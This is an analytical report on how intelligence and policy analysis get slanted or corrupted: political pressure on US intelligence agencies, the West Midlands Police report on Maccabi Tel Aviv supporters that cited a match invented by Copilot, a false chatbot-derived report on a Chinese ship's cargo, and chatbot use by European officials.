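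The government released the memo in early May after a freedom of information request. About a week later, Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said she was working to end the politicization of intelligence, but published no evidence that either had slanted anything. No one has published proof that the memo was the reason for the dismissals, though the timing makes it look likely.

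Asking analysts to look again is a normal part of a senior official's job, and Kent had grounds to ask because the FBI had reports that supported a different conclusion. But his email asked the council to make sure that the paper couldn't be used against the president. Only one conclusion could satisfy that request, whereas a request to reconsider the FBI's evidence could have led to either.

### The case that earlier work was biased

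The administration argues that it inherited biased analysis and is correcting it. Its best evidence may be a review by CIA analysts that John Ratcliffe, the agency's director, released in July 2025. The analysts examined the intelligence agencies' January 2017 assessment that Russia had interfered in the 2016 election and that President Putin had aspired to help Trump win. They found that the agencies had rushed the work and that the CIA had expressed more confidence in its judgement of Putin's aims than the evidence supported. They also criticised agency heads for attaching a summary of the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified allegations about Trump, over the objections of senior CIA officers. But they did not overturn the main conclusions, and a bipartisan Senate report had called the assessment sound in 2020.

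That review named particular mistakes, which others could then dispute. The CIA's action of February 2026 is harder to judge. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers appointed by the president, had read hundreds of CIA reports from the past decade and picked out 19. An internal review led by the agency's deputy director agreed with the board. Ratcliffe ordered all 19 retracted or substantively revised, saying in the CIA's announcement, "There is absolutely no room for bias in our work."

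Ratcliffe released three of the papers in redacted form. One, from January 2015, described pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa. Another, from July 2020, warned that contraceptive shortages during the pandemic threatened economic development. The third, from October 2021, was about women who promote white extremist violence. The papers date from three presidencies, including Trump's first term, so if they were slanted, the analysts' own leanings are a more likely source than a wish to please whoever was in office.

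There is a reasonable argument for examining papers like these, because an agency has limited time and its choice of subjects can reflect what its staff care about, even if every sentence is accurate. A president who wanted to know about missile programmes might fairly ask why analysts were studying contraceptives. The analysts could answer that population growth and economic trouble affect whether governments survive, which is a normal subject for intelligence.

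But the announcement did not specify which sentences in the three papers broke which standard, or which of the 19 papers the agency had retracted and which it had revised. The other 16 remain secret. The announcement also described the three papers as departing from "the President's expectations" that analysts stay independent of any agenda, which is an odd standard for judging independence from politics.

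A review like this can also create a slant if it looks for bias in only one direction. Suppose an agency has 400 reports, of which 20 lean left and 20 lean right. If a board looks only for left-leaning reports and retracts those 20, each retraction may be justified, but the remaining 380 reports will lean right overall, and the agency will have announced that it has dealt with bias. The CIA has not said how the board chose what to read or whether it flagged anything that had favoured the administration, so outsiders cannot rule this out.

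### What dismissals teach

Other removals followed those at the National Intelligence Council. In June 2025, after American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites, a preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months. Trump had said that the sites were obliterated. In August the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, dismissed the agency's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, and officials cited a loss of confidence. The assessment may well have underestimated the damage, since the Pentagon soon estimated a delay of up to two years. But the agency had marked it as preliminary and low confidence, and seeing their director dismissed after such an assessment gives analysts a reason not to write similar ones.

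The same month, Gabbard revoked the security clearances of 37 current and former officials. She accused them as a group of offences such as politicizing or leaking intelligence, but published no evidence against individuals. By July 2026 she had left office. Myre (2026) reports in *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* that critics say Trump is dismantling much of what the government built after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

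Critics worry most that analysts will keep quiet. Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that analysts are learning from firings and lost clearances that "silence is the only job security". Jim Himes, a Democratic congressman, told Reuters there was "absolutely evidence" of analysts hesitating to write on controversial topics, in a story The Jerusalem Post ran as *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*.

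Shane Harris reported in The Atlantic on 10 July 2026 that a survey by the CIA's ombudsman found a significant rise in the number of employees worried about political influence on analysis since Trump's second term began. Respondents were particularly dispirited by the revoked clearances. Raw Story's *CIA staffers secretly admit they're scared by Trump's impact on agency* (2026) summarises the article. The agency has not published the results, and Harris relied on unnamed people who knew them. The 2015 survey at Central Command was weak, but it at least came with percentages, a response count and other commands for comparison.

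The critics are probably right that the dismissals make analysts more cautious. A single public reprimand at Central Command, which may have been deserved, had that effect on some analysts, and losing a career is a much stronger signal. The size of the effect is unknown and will be hard to measure, because there is nothing to inspect when an analyst decides not to write a paper. In *After Good Faith*, Curlee (2026) wants the new Congress to demand answers. Congressional investigators could at least compare what analysts wrote before and after the dismissals, and ask which subjects they had dropped.

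Dismissals can also improve candour, for example by removing a manager who punishes disagreement. The analysts who pressed for corrections after the Iraq war would have welcomed such a dismissal. The effect depends on which conduct people believe was punished. The two council leaders were dismissed soon after the public release of a memo that contradicted the president, and their colleagues probably concluded that the memo was the reason, whatever Gabbard intended.

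The president also loses by this. Suppose he hopes to hear that a foreign government is directing a gang, and the chance that it is true is 30 per cent. If his analysts report honestly and are right nine times out of ten, he can be 79 per cent sure when they say yes. Now suppose that half of the analysts who would have said no are frightened into saying yes. He will hear yes far more often, but each time he can be only about 43 per cent sure. He has made the answer he wanted nearly worthless, and he won't notice unless he knows how frightened his analysts are.

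### Who may correct the draft

Grove, Gabbard and Ratcliffe all had legitimate authority to correct analysis. Someone must have it, because drafts are often wrong and unsupervised analysts could slant their papers as they pleased. But the same authority lets an editor add a slant as well as remove one, and the editor will describe either change as improving the draft.

AI drafting lets fewer people alter more reports. Central Command's leaders needed several people working through the night to edit a few reports, whereas a model applies a single standing instruction to every report it drafts. Someone trying to correct a political lean in the model could write such an instruction in good faith and push the reports too far the other way. The federal rules on neutral AI carry the same risk.

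Slant that came from a model's instructions would also be harder to investigate. The inspector general could tell that "flee" had become "leave" from the analyst's original draft, which Central Command had kept. A model told to avoid emotional language might write "leave" from the start, so investigators would have no earlier version to compare. The main evidence would be the instruction itself, if somebody had kept it along with a record of who wrote it.

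## The police report on Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters, 2025

On 6 November 2025 Aston Villa played the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham without any visiting supporters. A local advisory group had barred them three weeks earlier on the recommendation of West Midlands Police. After the ban, the police gave the group a written report on their evidence. It exaggerated what Maccabi supporters had done in Amsterdam the year before, and it cited a match against West Ham United that never took place. The false match came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant built on a language model. The police had kept so few records that investigators struggled to trace the other errors.

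### How the ban came about

Birmingham's safety advisory group advises the city council on safety certificates for sports grounds. The council was formally responsible for the decision, but the group depended on the police to tell it how dangerous the match would be, so in effect the group was the principal and the police were the drafter. Within the force, a gold commander set the strategy, a silver commander planned how to carry it out, and bronze commanders each handled one part, such as intelligence.

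Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, sent the home secretary a letter on 14 January 2026 reconstructing what the force did. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) draws on about 200 documents, 20 interviews and recordings of the group's meetings. Cooke called the findings preliminary.

At a planning meeting on 22 September, the police still assumed that away supporters would come, the radio station LBC reported. They changed their minds after a video call on 1 October with Dutch commanders who had policed Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024.

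Both sides had committed violence in Amsterdam. According to an account from the city's archive, Stadsarchief Amsterdam, about 50 Maccabi supporters pulled a Palestinian flag off a building just after midnight on 7 November, and supporters clashed with pro-Palestinian groups. The following night, according to the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security's *Disturbances in Amsterdam on 7 and 8 November 2024* (2025), attackers threatened and beat people who were Jewish or who they thought were Jewish.

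On 7 October the silver commander briefed the advisory group orally. Cooke watched the recording and found it materially accurate, apart from a colleague's mistake about the number of Palestinian flags burned in Amsterdam. Two days later the group's chair asked the police for a "slightly more clear rationale" for keeping the supporters out. The gold commander replied on 10 October with a letter that lacked balance and contained several false statements about Amsterdam. On 16 October officers briefed the group orally again, without repeating those statements, and the group advised Aston Villa not to give Maccabi's supporters tickets.

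The prime minister, Keir Starmer, said the same day that the ban was the wrong decision. The group arranged to meet again on 24 October for what its chair called "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue", and asked the police to put their evidence in writing. The silver commander wrote the report, and the force's most senior level approved it. It contained much more material than the police had presented before the ban, and more errors. The ban stayed in place.

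The request for a written report was reasonable, but by then the force had to defend a recommendation that the prime minister had publicly rejected. The Home Affairs Committee, the MPs who oversee the Home Office, concluded in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) that the group had accepted the recommendation on very little evidence and then given the police a chance to "further harden" their case.

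### The eight inaccuracies

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the written report, as examples rather than a complete count.

| What the police wrote | What inspectors found | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in the UK against West Ham on 9 November 2023 | There was no such match | Invention, attributed to Copilot |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers over several days | Dutch commanders said 1,200; police records of the call had about 2,000 | Unsupported figure |
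| Over 200 of the 2,800 travelling supporters had links to the Israeli military | The police had combined several sources and stated the result as fact | Conflation |
| 500 to 600 supporters intentionally targeted "Muslim communities" | Some supporters targeted individuals, but not the areas where Muslims live | Exaggeration |
| These supporters tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police mentioned one flag; official reports recorded three incidents involving flags | Exaggeration |
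| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | There was one report of an assault on one driver, and damage to other vehicles | Exaggeration |
| They threw "innocent members of the public into the river" | Somebody, apparently from a pro-Palestinian group, threw one Maccabi supporter into a canal | Reversal |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing | Exaggeration |

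Cooke attributed only the West Ham match to AI. The other seven errors all made the disorder look worse or the supporters look more dangerous. If each error had been equally likely to go either way, all seven would go the same way only about once in 64 times. This overstates the case a little, because Cooke chose the examples and some of the errors probably share a source, but the pattern still looks much more like slant than carelessness with numbers. Cooke blamed confirmation bias and found no evidence of antisemitism or malign intent.

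The error about the canal is the hardest to excuse, because inspectors learned that the police had reviewed the official Dutch reports, which correctly recorded who ended up in the water. In the letter of 10 October, the gold commander wrote that "people were thrown into the river". Two weeks later, the silver commander reported that Maccabi supporters had thrown members of the public in.

The stated number of Dutch officers also rose between the two documents, from 2,000 to 5,000. Dutch commanders told inspectors that the 5,000 they mentioned during the call was the number of officers deployed in Paris for a match involving Israel's national team. In the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Craig Guildford, the chief constable of West Midlands Police, instead told MPs that 5,000 was a "professional assumption" about how many officers the Dutch would have needed over several days.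 Nobody had checked this estimate with Amsterdam, and the police presented it as a fact about what the Dutch had done.

The police also used a genuine quotation in a misleading way that an editor checking the quotation would have missed. They told MPs that Dutch commanders never wanted Maccabi to play in Amsterdam again. The Dutch police confirmed the remark but said it referred to the confrontation between supporters and locals, not just the supporters' behaviour.

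The police also made the account more one-sided by selectively omitting information. In early September they had received intelligence, which they rated as high-confidence, that some people in Birmingham planned to "arm themselves" against the visitors. Officers did discuss local hostility with the advisory group, and Cooke found that the group had considered protest as well as the supporters' conduct. But the police's evidence to the group and their public statements focused heavily on the danger from Maccabi supporters.

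This affected which options looked sensible. Keeping the visitors away was an obvious answer if they were the main danger, but the police had more reason to consider protecting them if they were also likely victims. Mark Roberts, the national lead for football policing, told MPs how police had once handled Glasgow Rangers supporters travelling to Manchester, where an earlier Rangers match had ended in a riot. The supporters gathered in nearby Wigan, received their tickets only once they were on coaches, and went straight to the ground and back under escort. West Midlands Police had considered something similar using another local football ground.

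### What Copilot contributed

The invented match reached police commanders long before the ban. Guildford (2026) gave the dates in a letter to the committee on 15 January. On 5 September the force's intelligence manager asked Copilot when Maccabi had last played in the UK and emailed the result to the silver commander, then presented it on 17 September at the first meeting chaired by the gold commander. The match reached the advisory group only in the written report, dated 23 October.

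The West Ham error almost certainly did not cause the ban. The police had the incorrect information for weeks while they still planned to admit the supporters, and the advisory group first read about it a week after advising the club. The sentence Cooke quotes also does not mention any trouble at the match.

Roberts told MPs that the national police database for football had no record of Maccabi playing in the country. The club had played there, but nobody had logged any incidents. Paul Kohler, one of the MPs, suggested that this was the answer the police needed. Instead, an officer had searched Google and the intelligence manager had used Copilot, which supplied a date, a competition and an opponent. The lack of logged incidents was more useful for a risk assessment than the name of the club's last opponent.

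Five weeks after Cooke's letter, the committee disclosed that Copilot was the source of more than the West Ham match. MPs had seen confidential evidence that "some of the key claims" about Amsterdam came from a Copilot query. They also learned that an AI search had produced some of the questionable material in the gold commander's letter of 10 October. That letter went to the group's chair six days before the ban, so AI may have influenced the original decision.

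The size of that influence is hard to judge. Officers did not repeat the letter's errors in their oral briefing on 16 October, but Cooke thought the commanders would still have had them in mind when making their recommendation. The committee did not identify which claims came from Copilot or publish the prompts. Copilot might have invented the claims or repeated exaggerations from news reports. An officer might also have asked it a leading question. A record of each claim's origin, including the prompts, would have shown which of these happened.

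The ban would probably have happened without AI. Roberts said the "tipping point" was the information from the Dutch, which came from a conversation between police officers. Guildford also told MPs that the force wanted to avoid a repeat of the disorder Legia Warsaw supporters caused in 2023. An officer worried about more disorder would have found the worst account of events in Amsterdam easy to believe, whether it came from a colleague or a program.

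### The checks that failed

Some of the material in the written report never went through the force's intelligence structure, and the bronze commander for intelligence took no part in preparing it. Cooke concluded that the police had not properly validated what they gave the group. But the error about the West Ham match came from the intelligence manager, so sending the report through the same unit might not have removed it. Someone needed to look up the fixture, which would have taken a minute, but nobody did so in seven weeks.

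Nobody recorded the call with the Dutch police. The chief inspector who took part made handwritten notes and briefed the silver commander that evening and the gold commander the next day. He typed the notes into an email on 9 October, eight days after the call, and did not keep the originals. Accounts of the call vary, and Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch had said or how the chief inspector had understood them. Investigators therefore cannot tell which errors began as a misunderstanding on the call and which the police introduced later.

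The force gathered some information about Maccabi's other matches but spoke only to the Dutch police. It apparently did not contact forces in other countries where the club had played more recently. Reports of either quiet evenings or further trouble would have helped show whether Amsterdam was typical.

The police also heard too few views at home. They consulted the Community Security Trust, a national Jewish charity, whose representative warned them that he did not speak for Birmingham's Jews and that a ban would feel like an attack on the Jewish community. They did not consult local Jewish representatives until after recommending the ban, though in the meantime they heard from many people who opposed the visit. On 7 October they nevertheless told the advisory group that Jewish community groups were among those who had raised concerns about the match.

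The group could have checked some of this itself, since the events in Amsterdam were public record. But the police sent more officers than usual to its meetings, and more senior ones, and argued so forcefully that Cooke thought members had little choice but to agree. Some members also wanted the match stopped. One councillor who had promoted a petition to cancel it attended the meeting of 7 October without declaring an interest. MPs found no proof that politics had decided the outcome, but said they could not rule it out.

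### How the errors came to light

The correction began when someone leaked the written report to the media, including sensitive intelligence that the police should have removed before giving the report to the group. The Sunday Times showed parts of it to the Dutch police and reported on 23 November, more than two weeks after the match, that they did not recognise some of its claims.

Simon Foster, the elected police and crime commissioner who oversees the force, had not caught the errors. He reviewed the information about Amsterdam and raised no concerns about it in a letter to MPs on 20 November. On 1 December he read them long passages from the Dutch inspectorate's report, which contradicted the police account, but said in the same session that he was "satisfied" with Guildford's confidence in the intelligence.

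Guildford told MPs that day that the reference to the West Ham match came from "social media scraping" and denied that anyone had used AI to find it. On 6 January he told them, "We do not use AI", and said that an officer had found the match through Google. But according to minutes from before the Aston Villa match, quoted in The Jewish Chronicle, the force already had a policy on who could use Copilot and for what.

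But someone else in the force told Cooke's inspectors that the match was "an AI hallucination". Guildford learned on 9 January that the intelligence manager had used Copilot, and he wrote to the committee on 12 January to correct his evidence. The MPs accepted that he had not misled them intentionally, but they criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" because people within the force had disclosed the use of Copilot by 6 January and MPs had asked him about AI more than a month earlier.

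Guildford's false answers had a similar origin to the report's errors. This time he was the official being briefed, and he relied on an incorrect note his staff had written about how the match had got into the report.

### What followed

Shabana Mahmood, the home secretary, said she had no confidence in Guildford, who took early retirement in January 2026 (Harris, 2026, *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban*). The Home Affairs Committee's report in February agreed with Cooke about confirmation bias and found that the police had failed to do "even basic due diligence". It recommended that elected politicians no longer sit on safety advisory groups and that the government consider how much challenge the groups should provide. In its response, which the committee published in April, the government agreed to explore stronger guidance for the groups.

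The police conduct watchdog, the IOPC (2026), opened an investigation on 19 January. By 26 August it had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence and notified five people that it was investigating their conduct. Guildford, a senior officer and a staff member face possible findings of gross misconduct, and two other senior officers face possible findings of misconduct. The staff member is alleged to have obtained inaccurate information from AI searches and done nothing to keep it out of briefings. These remain allegations, and a notice does not mean that disciplinary proceedings will follow. The IOPC also says the 24 October report "underpinned" the ban, which is misleading because the group had already advised the ban on 16 October.

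Scott Green, the acting chief constable, suspended Copilot across the force and promised training, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *West Midlands Police pauses use of AI following Maccabi match hallucination*. The suspension was still in place in March. An earlier suspension would have prevented the West Ham error and perhaps some of the claims about Amsterdam, but not the unchecked estimate of 5,000 officers or the loss of the notes. The force's internal auditors did not examine the football operation, but Joyce (2026), in *Internal Audit Annual Report 2025/26*, identified poor record keeping as a common cause of weaknesses in many areas of the force's work.

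## The false report on a Chinese ship, 2026

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report said it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, and its author had taken the claim about the cargo from an AI chatbot. CNN first reported this on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The false claim was the only reason for the operation, whereas the invented football match in the West Midlands police report probably changed nothing.

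### What CNN's sources said

An analyst in Special Operations Command, which oversees the American military's commando forces, asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

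Commanders believed the report. Two of CNN's four sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and two said that aircraft were already in the air, according to the extracts in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Just before the planned boarding, officials examined the report more closely and found that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. The military called off the operation. One source described the report as "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", though the second claim is that person's judgement. Boarding the ship would probably have caused a serious dispute with China, but whether it led to fighting would have depended on how the crew and the Chinese government reacted.

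All four sources are anonymous. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Central Command also did not immediately respond to questions. The outline is probably right, since CNN had several sources and gave the military a chance to dispute it, but many details are missing.

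| Subject | What the sources said | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot | An analyst used one to interpret intelligence about the manifest | Which model it was and what the analyst asked |
| The cargo | It was not what the report claimed | What the ship was carrying and where it was going |
| Review | The report circulated in the usual format | Whether a supervisor or editor compared it with the sources |
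| Discovery | Officials looked into the report just before the operation | Who they were and what prompted them |
| Earlier errors | Comparable mistakes had happened before | How many, and whether anyone acted on them |

The most important missing detail is how the error was discovered. If it was caught by a check that officials always make before boarding a foreign ship, the last safeguard worked, though only after aircraft had taken off. If it was caught only because one officer happened to be suspicious, the same report might have led to a boarding on another day.

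The remark about earlier errors comes from The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, which summarises CNN's story. It is hard to estimate from one case how common such errors are, because the public hears only about mistakes that somebody caught and disclosed.

Some summaries of CNN's story introduce errors. CNN wrote that officials dug into a report "put together by a special operations command analyst" and found that AI had helped to generate it. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* wrongly credits this discovery to the analyst, who had missed the error in the report. This is an easy mistake to make when shortening a long sentence.

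### Why the chatbot's answer needed checking

Asking a chatbot about the manifest was a reasonable first step, because cargo descriptions can be vague and many parts have both nuclear and ordinary uses, as the aluminium tubes did in the dispute over Iraq. The mistake was treating the chatbot's answer as a finding.

Nuclear weapons components are so rare on cargo ships that even an accurate tool would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one ship in 10,000 carries them, and a chatbot always spots them but also wrongly reports them on one harmless ship in 1,000. Across 10,000 ships, it would raise one true alarm and about ten false ones, so roughly 1 alarm in 11 would be right. An alarm would be more likely to be right if the analyst already had good reason to suspect this ship, but CNN's account doesn't make clear whether the analyst did.

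The Maritime Executive points out that the newest models are less likely than older ones to make things up. A better model would help less than one might expect. If the chatbot in the example were ten times more accurate and raised a false alarm on only one harmless ship in 10,000, about half of its alarms would still be false. Analysts who rarely saw it make a mistake might also check it less often.

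Mixing public and classified material probably made the answer harder to question. A reader told that a conclusion rests partly on intercepted messages may assume that the messages describe the cargo, when they might mention only the ship or its owner. Many readers would not have permission to read the messages. Brian Jones faced the same obstacle when he objected to the Iraq dossier.

Checking whether each source was genuine might not have exposed the error, because every intercept and web page could have been accurate even though none supported the conclusion. Somebody had to compare the conclusion with the sources, as the officials who stopped the operation apparently did.

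### Why readers trusted the format

Schuler writes that the report's familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Commanders can't recheck every report, so they look for signs that somebody else has done so. A standard layout used to be a fairly good sign, though never proof, because it was hard to produce a convincing report without doing some of the usual work of finding sources, describing them and getting the text past colleagues. A model can now produce the same layout in seconds from an unchecked claim.

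This can make reports much less reliable even if most analysts remain careful. Suppose analysts receive 100 alarming leads, of which 10 are true, and proper checks let through all 10 true leads and one false one. A commander can reasonably trust the format, because 10 of the 11 resulting reports are right. Now suppose analysts skip the checks on one lead in five and have a model write those reports. About 18 of the 90 false leads would reach the commander this way. The commander would read about 29 reports that all looked equally finished, but only 10 would be right. The share of true reports would have fallen from about nine in ten to about one in three.

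Using a model to format a report removes clues about where the content came from, even though the task seems safe because the model isn't supposed to change the content. If an analyst pastes a chatbot's answer into an email, a colleague may recognise it and ask what the sources were. Once a model has rewritten that answer as a standard report, it looks like the analyst's own work. The model could also have dropped a caveat while formatting, if the chatbot's original answer included one. Apparently nobody had told the report's readers about the AI, since officials discovered its use only when they looked closely.

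Distance from the analyst may have made readers rely on the format even more. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) quotes a letter from three senators that attributes the report to Special Operations Command Pacific. If that is correct, some of the people preparing to act on the report in the Middle East probably worked for a different headquarters from the analyst and may have known nothing about the analyst's past work.

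Commanders probably had reasons to act besides the format. A claim about nuclear weapons components during a war with Iran would have alarmed them in almost any format. Waiting also seemed risky because the ship might deliver its cargo.

### The case for speed

The analyst was doing roughly what the Pentagon had been urging its staff to do. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, released a strategy to make the American military an "AI-first" force. It covers work from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", which means carrying out the steps from finding a target to attacking it. A memo announcing the strategy promised to give AI models to the department's three million civilian and military personnel, at all classification levels. "We will unleash experimentation, eliminate bureaucratic barriers," Hegseth said in a speech quoted by The Jerusalem Post.

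On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their technology in classified systems. Warren (2026), in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, complained to Hegseth that the department had provided "virtually no details" about the contracts. CNN did not name the chatbot, so outsiders can't tell whether it came from one of these companies.

The CIA is also expanding its use of AI. Its deputy director said in April 2026 that it had already produced a report without a human analyst and planned to give its staff AI "co-workers". The agency says people will still make the decisions. Readers of the ship report had no particular reason to be suspicious of it, but the CIA's readers would at least have one if the agency told them which reports AI had written.

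Officials have a serious argument for using AI to work faster. The United States collects huge volumes of raw intelligence, and without AI a warning might go unread until it was too late. Officials told CNN that AI can speed up decisions about which targets to strike and which forces to move. They also said the country must not fall behind in case it one day has to fight China.

But the ship case is a poor argument for skipping checks, because officials checked the report after preparations began and before the planned boarding. Checking it before it circulated would probably have taken little time, and the aircraft could have stayed on the ground.

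Finding people to do the checking may be harder. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. His remarks appear in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an article about an American strike on an Iranian school. He also said that choosing and checking targets had declined as a career over two decades, and that even in 2017 he could barely find people to do it. If AI lets each analyst write five times as many reports, these few specialists will have five times as many to check.

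The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI require its systems to be traceable and reliable, and make personnel responsible for exercising appropriate judgement over them. In a narrow sense, people made the decisions in the ship case, since an analyst sent the report and commanders chose to act on it. But the commanders had not checked the claim they relied on, so the chatbot's answer largely determined how they used their formal authority over the operation.

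CNN reported that the military and intelligence agencies had no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. Different organisations use different tools under different orders and safety rules. Some variation is sensible, because a budget summary needs less checking than a report that could start a military operation. It becomes a problem when one organisation acts on another's report, because the reader can't tell which checks the author had to make. Intelligence agencies do have common standards for describing sources, which still apply when an analyst uses AI, but somebody has to check that the analyst followed them.

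### Calls for an investigation

Within days of CNN's story, the senior Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for investigations. They wrote to Hegseth and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, asking them to give inspectors general unrestricted access. They also wanted investigators to find out whether AI-enabled targeting had led to other significant, undisclosed failures.

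The senators' letter does not confirm CNN's account. It relies on "a public report" and refers only to "potential AI-hallucination", although the senators sit on committees that oversee intelligence and defence and so are better placed than most people to learn what happened.

The letter also cites reports that an AI targeting platform used outdated map data in a strike on Minab, in Iran. The strike hit an elementary school and killed 123 children, according to a later letter from two House Democrats. Officials could find the false cargo claim by comparing the report with its sources, but a target list based on an old map would match its source, so somebody would have to check how old the map was.

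The senators blamed the administration, which they said had put the speed of AI adoption ahead of effective governance. They criticised its decision to revoke National Security Memorandum 25, an earlier directive on the use of AI in national security. In June, before the ship story broke, Coons and Reed had introduced a bill to require human safeguards around defence AI (Senator Coons's office, *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards*, 2026).

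The two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to President Trump in late October asking for a closed-door briefing by 11 November. Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, reports that they cited the ship as an example of AI misuse but were also concerned about Trump's own use of chatbots. They referred to press reports that in December 2025 he spent hours talking to Grok, the AI assistant of his former adviser Elon Musk, and asked it how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of President Maduro. If those reports are accurate, Trump was getting answers from a model with no analyst in between to check them.

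Raskin and Garcia argued that the law on presidential records covers what Trump and his staff type into a chatbot and what they get back. The National Archives advises agency staff to keep a record of their AI use and its results if they rely on it in making decisions. But each agency decides when a query is an official record rather than a personal convenience, and an analyst might reasonably think a quick question about a manifest doesn't count. If the analyst's exchange with the chatbot still exists, an inspector general could see whether the wording of the question encouraged the answer about nuclear components, and whether the chatbot gave a warning that the finished report left out.

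## Chatbots that advise ministers and civil servants in Europe

European ministers and civil servants also put questions to chatbots, but outsiders know very little about what they ask. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns for accountable use of algorithms and has offices in Germany and Switzerland, studied those two countries and the United Kingdom in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* (April 2026). Oliver Marsh, who used to work for the British government, and Michele Loi of the University of Milan searched official registers, sent information requests and tested models with prompts of the kind officials might write. In one test, the model gave a different answer about which side the evidence supported when the email came from a different party's politician with a different concern. The tests were small, though, and don't show how often this happens.

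### What officials use

The British government built its own chatbot, Redbox, on top of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In summer 2025 it had over 6,000 users, who sent about 30,000 messages a week. By October the government was winding it down, partly because many departments could now use Microsoft's Copilot Chat for free. The Cabinet Office chose Google's Gemini as a replacement, and the Ministry of Justice arranged ChatGPT accounts for 2,500 civil servants. Anyone who had tested Redbox for slant that summer would have had to repeat the tests on other chatbots a few months later.

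The Swiss federal government has a chatbot called GovGPT, which runs on a Meta model. Swiss newspapers have written about it repeatedly, but AlgorithmWatch found nothing about it on official government websites. In Germany, Chancellor Friedrich Merz said in a speech that he had tried an AI tool on a planned pension law and found its output astonishing, "even down to specific wording". He gave no details of the tool.

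A British pilot with 20,000 civil servants found that tools like Copilot saved each person an average of 26 minutes a day, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). That would be more than two hours a week. *People Survey 2025* (Dunton, 2026) reports that in a survey of the whole civil service that autumn, only a quarter of respondents said AI saved them at least an hour a week. Both figures could be right, since the survey also reached people who seldom use AI. Neither figure shows whether officials spent less time typing or less time reading the evidence, and the second should concern a minister much more.

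In December 2026 the Telegraph ran 260 policy documents that Whitehall had released over four months through Pangram, a program that looks for patterns typical of machine-written text. The newspaper found that AI had written or helped to write 7 per cent of them, or about 18, according to a summary by the Russian news site Infox.ru, *Telegraph* (2026). One Ministry of Defence document scored 85 per cent.

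False alarms probably don't explain most of the 18 flagged documents. Pangram, the company that makes the detector, estimates that the tool wrongly flags about 1 human text in 10,000, so it would be unlikely to flag even one of 260 documents by mistake. If the true rate were a hundred times higher, two or three of the 18 would be mistakes. The rate for government documents could well be higher than Pangram's average, because many are formulaic or based on templates, and Pangram advises against using the detector on writing that is very much like that. But the detector may also have missed documents that officials rewrote after a model drafted them. The 85 per cent figure is roughly the share of the text that looked machine-written, and doesn't measure how much of the thinking AI did.

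A bigger problem is that the Telegraph could test only published documents, while submissions to ministers normally stay private. An official might also ask a chatbot which options to consider and then write the paper without it. The chatbot would then have shaped the decision without leaving any text for a detector to find.

The Ministry of Defence does not centrally track the use of AI in policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what AI produces, according to *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026), which draws on an information request. The ministry may therefore not know much more than the Telegraph about how its staff wrote the document that scored 85 per cent, and would probably have to ask them to find out.

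Ireland is stricter about answers to journalists and TDs, the members of the lower house of parliament. *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* (Hosford, 2026) reports that civil servants may use certain AI tools, but not to generate these answers. Such a rule is hard to enforce from outside. An official could also technically comply by asking a model to summarise the file and then writing the answer by hand, but the summary might leave out what the TD wanted to know. The British government relies on guidance instead. In March 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked what it tells civil servants about drafting policy advice with AI, and the minister's reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), pointed to training and an online "AI Knowledge Hub".

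### What information requests have revealed

The magazine New Scientist used a freedom of information request to obtain seven ChatGPT prompts written by Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. Those that AlgorithmWatch quotes are fairly innocuous. Kyle asked which podcasts to appear on, what "digital inclusion" meant and why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI. Only the last question comes close to asking for policy advice. When others asked for broader lists of prompts, the government rejected their requests as "vexatious".

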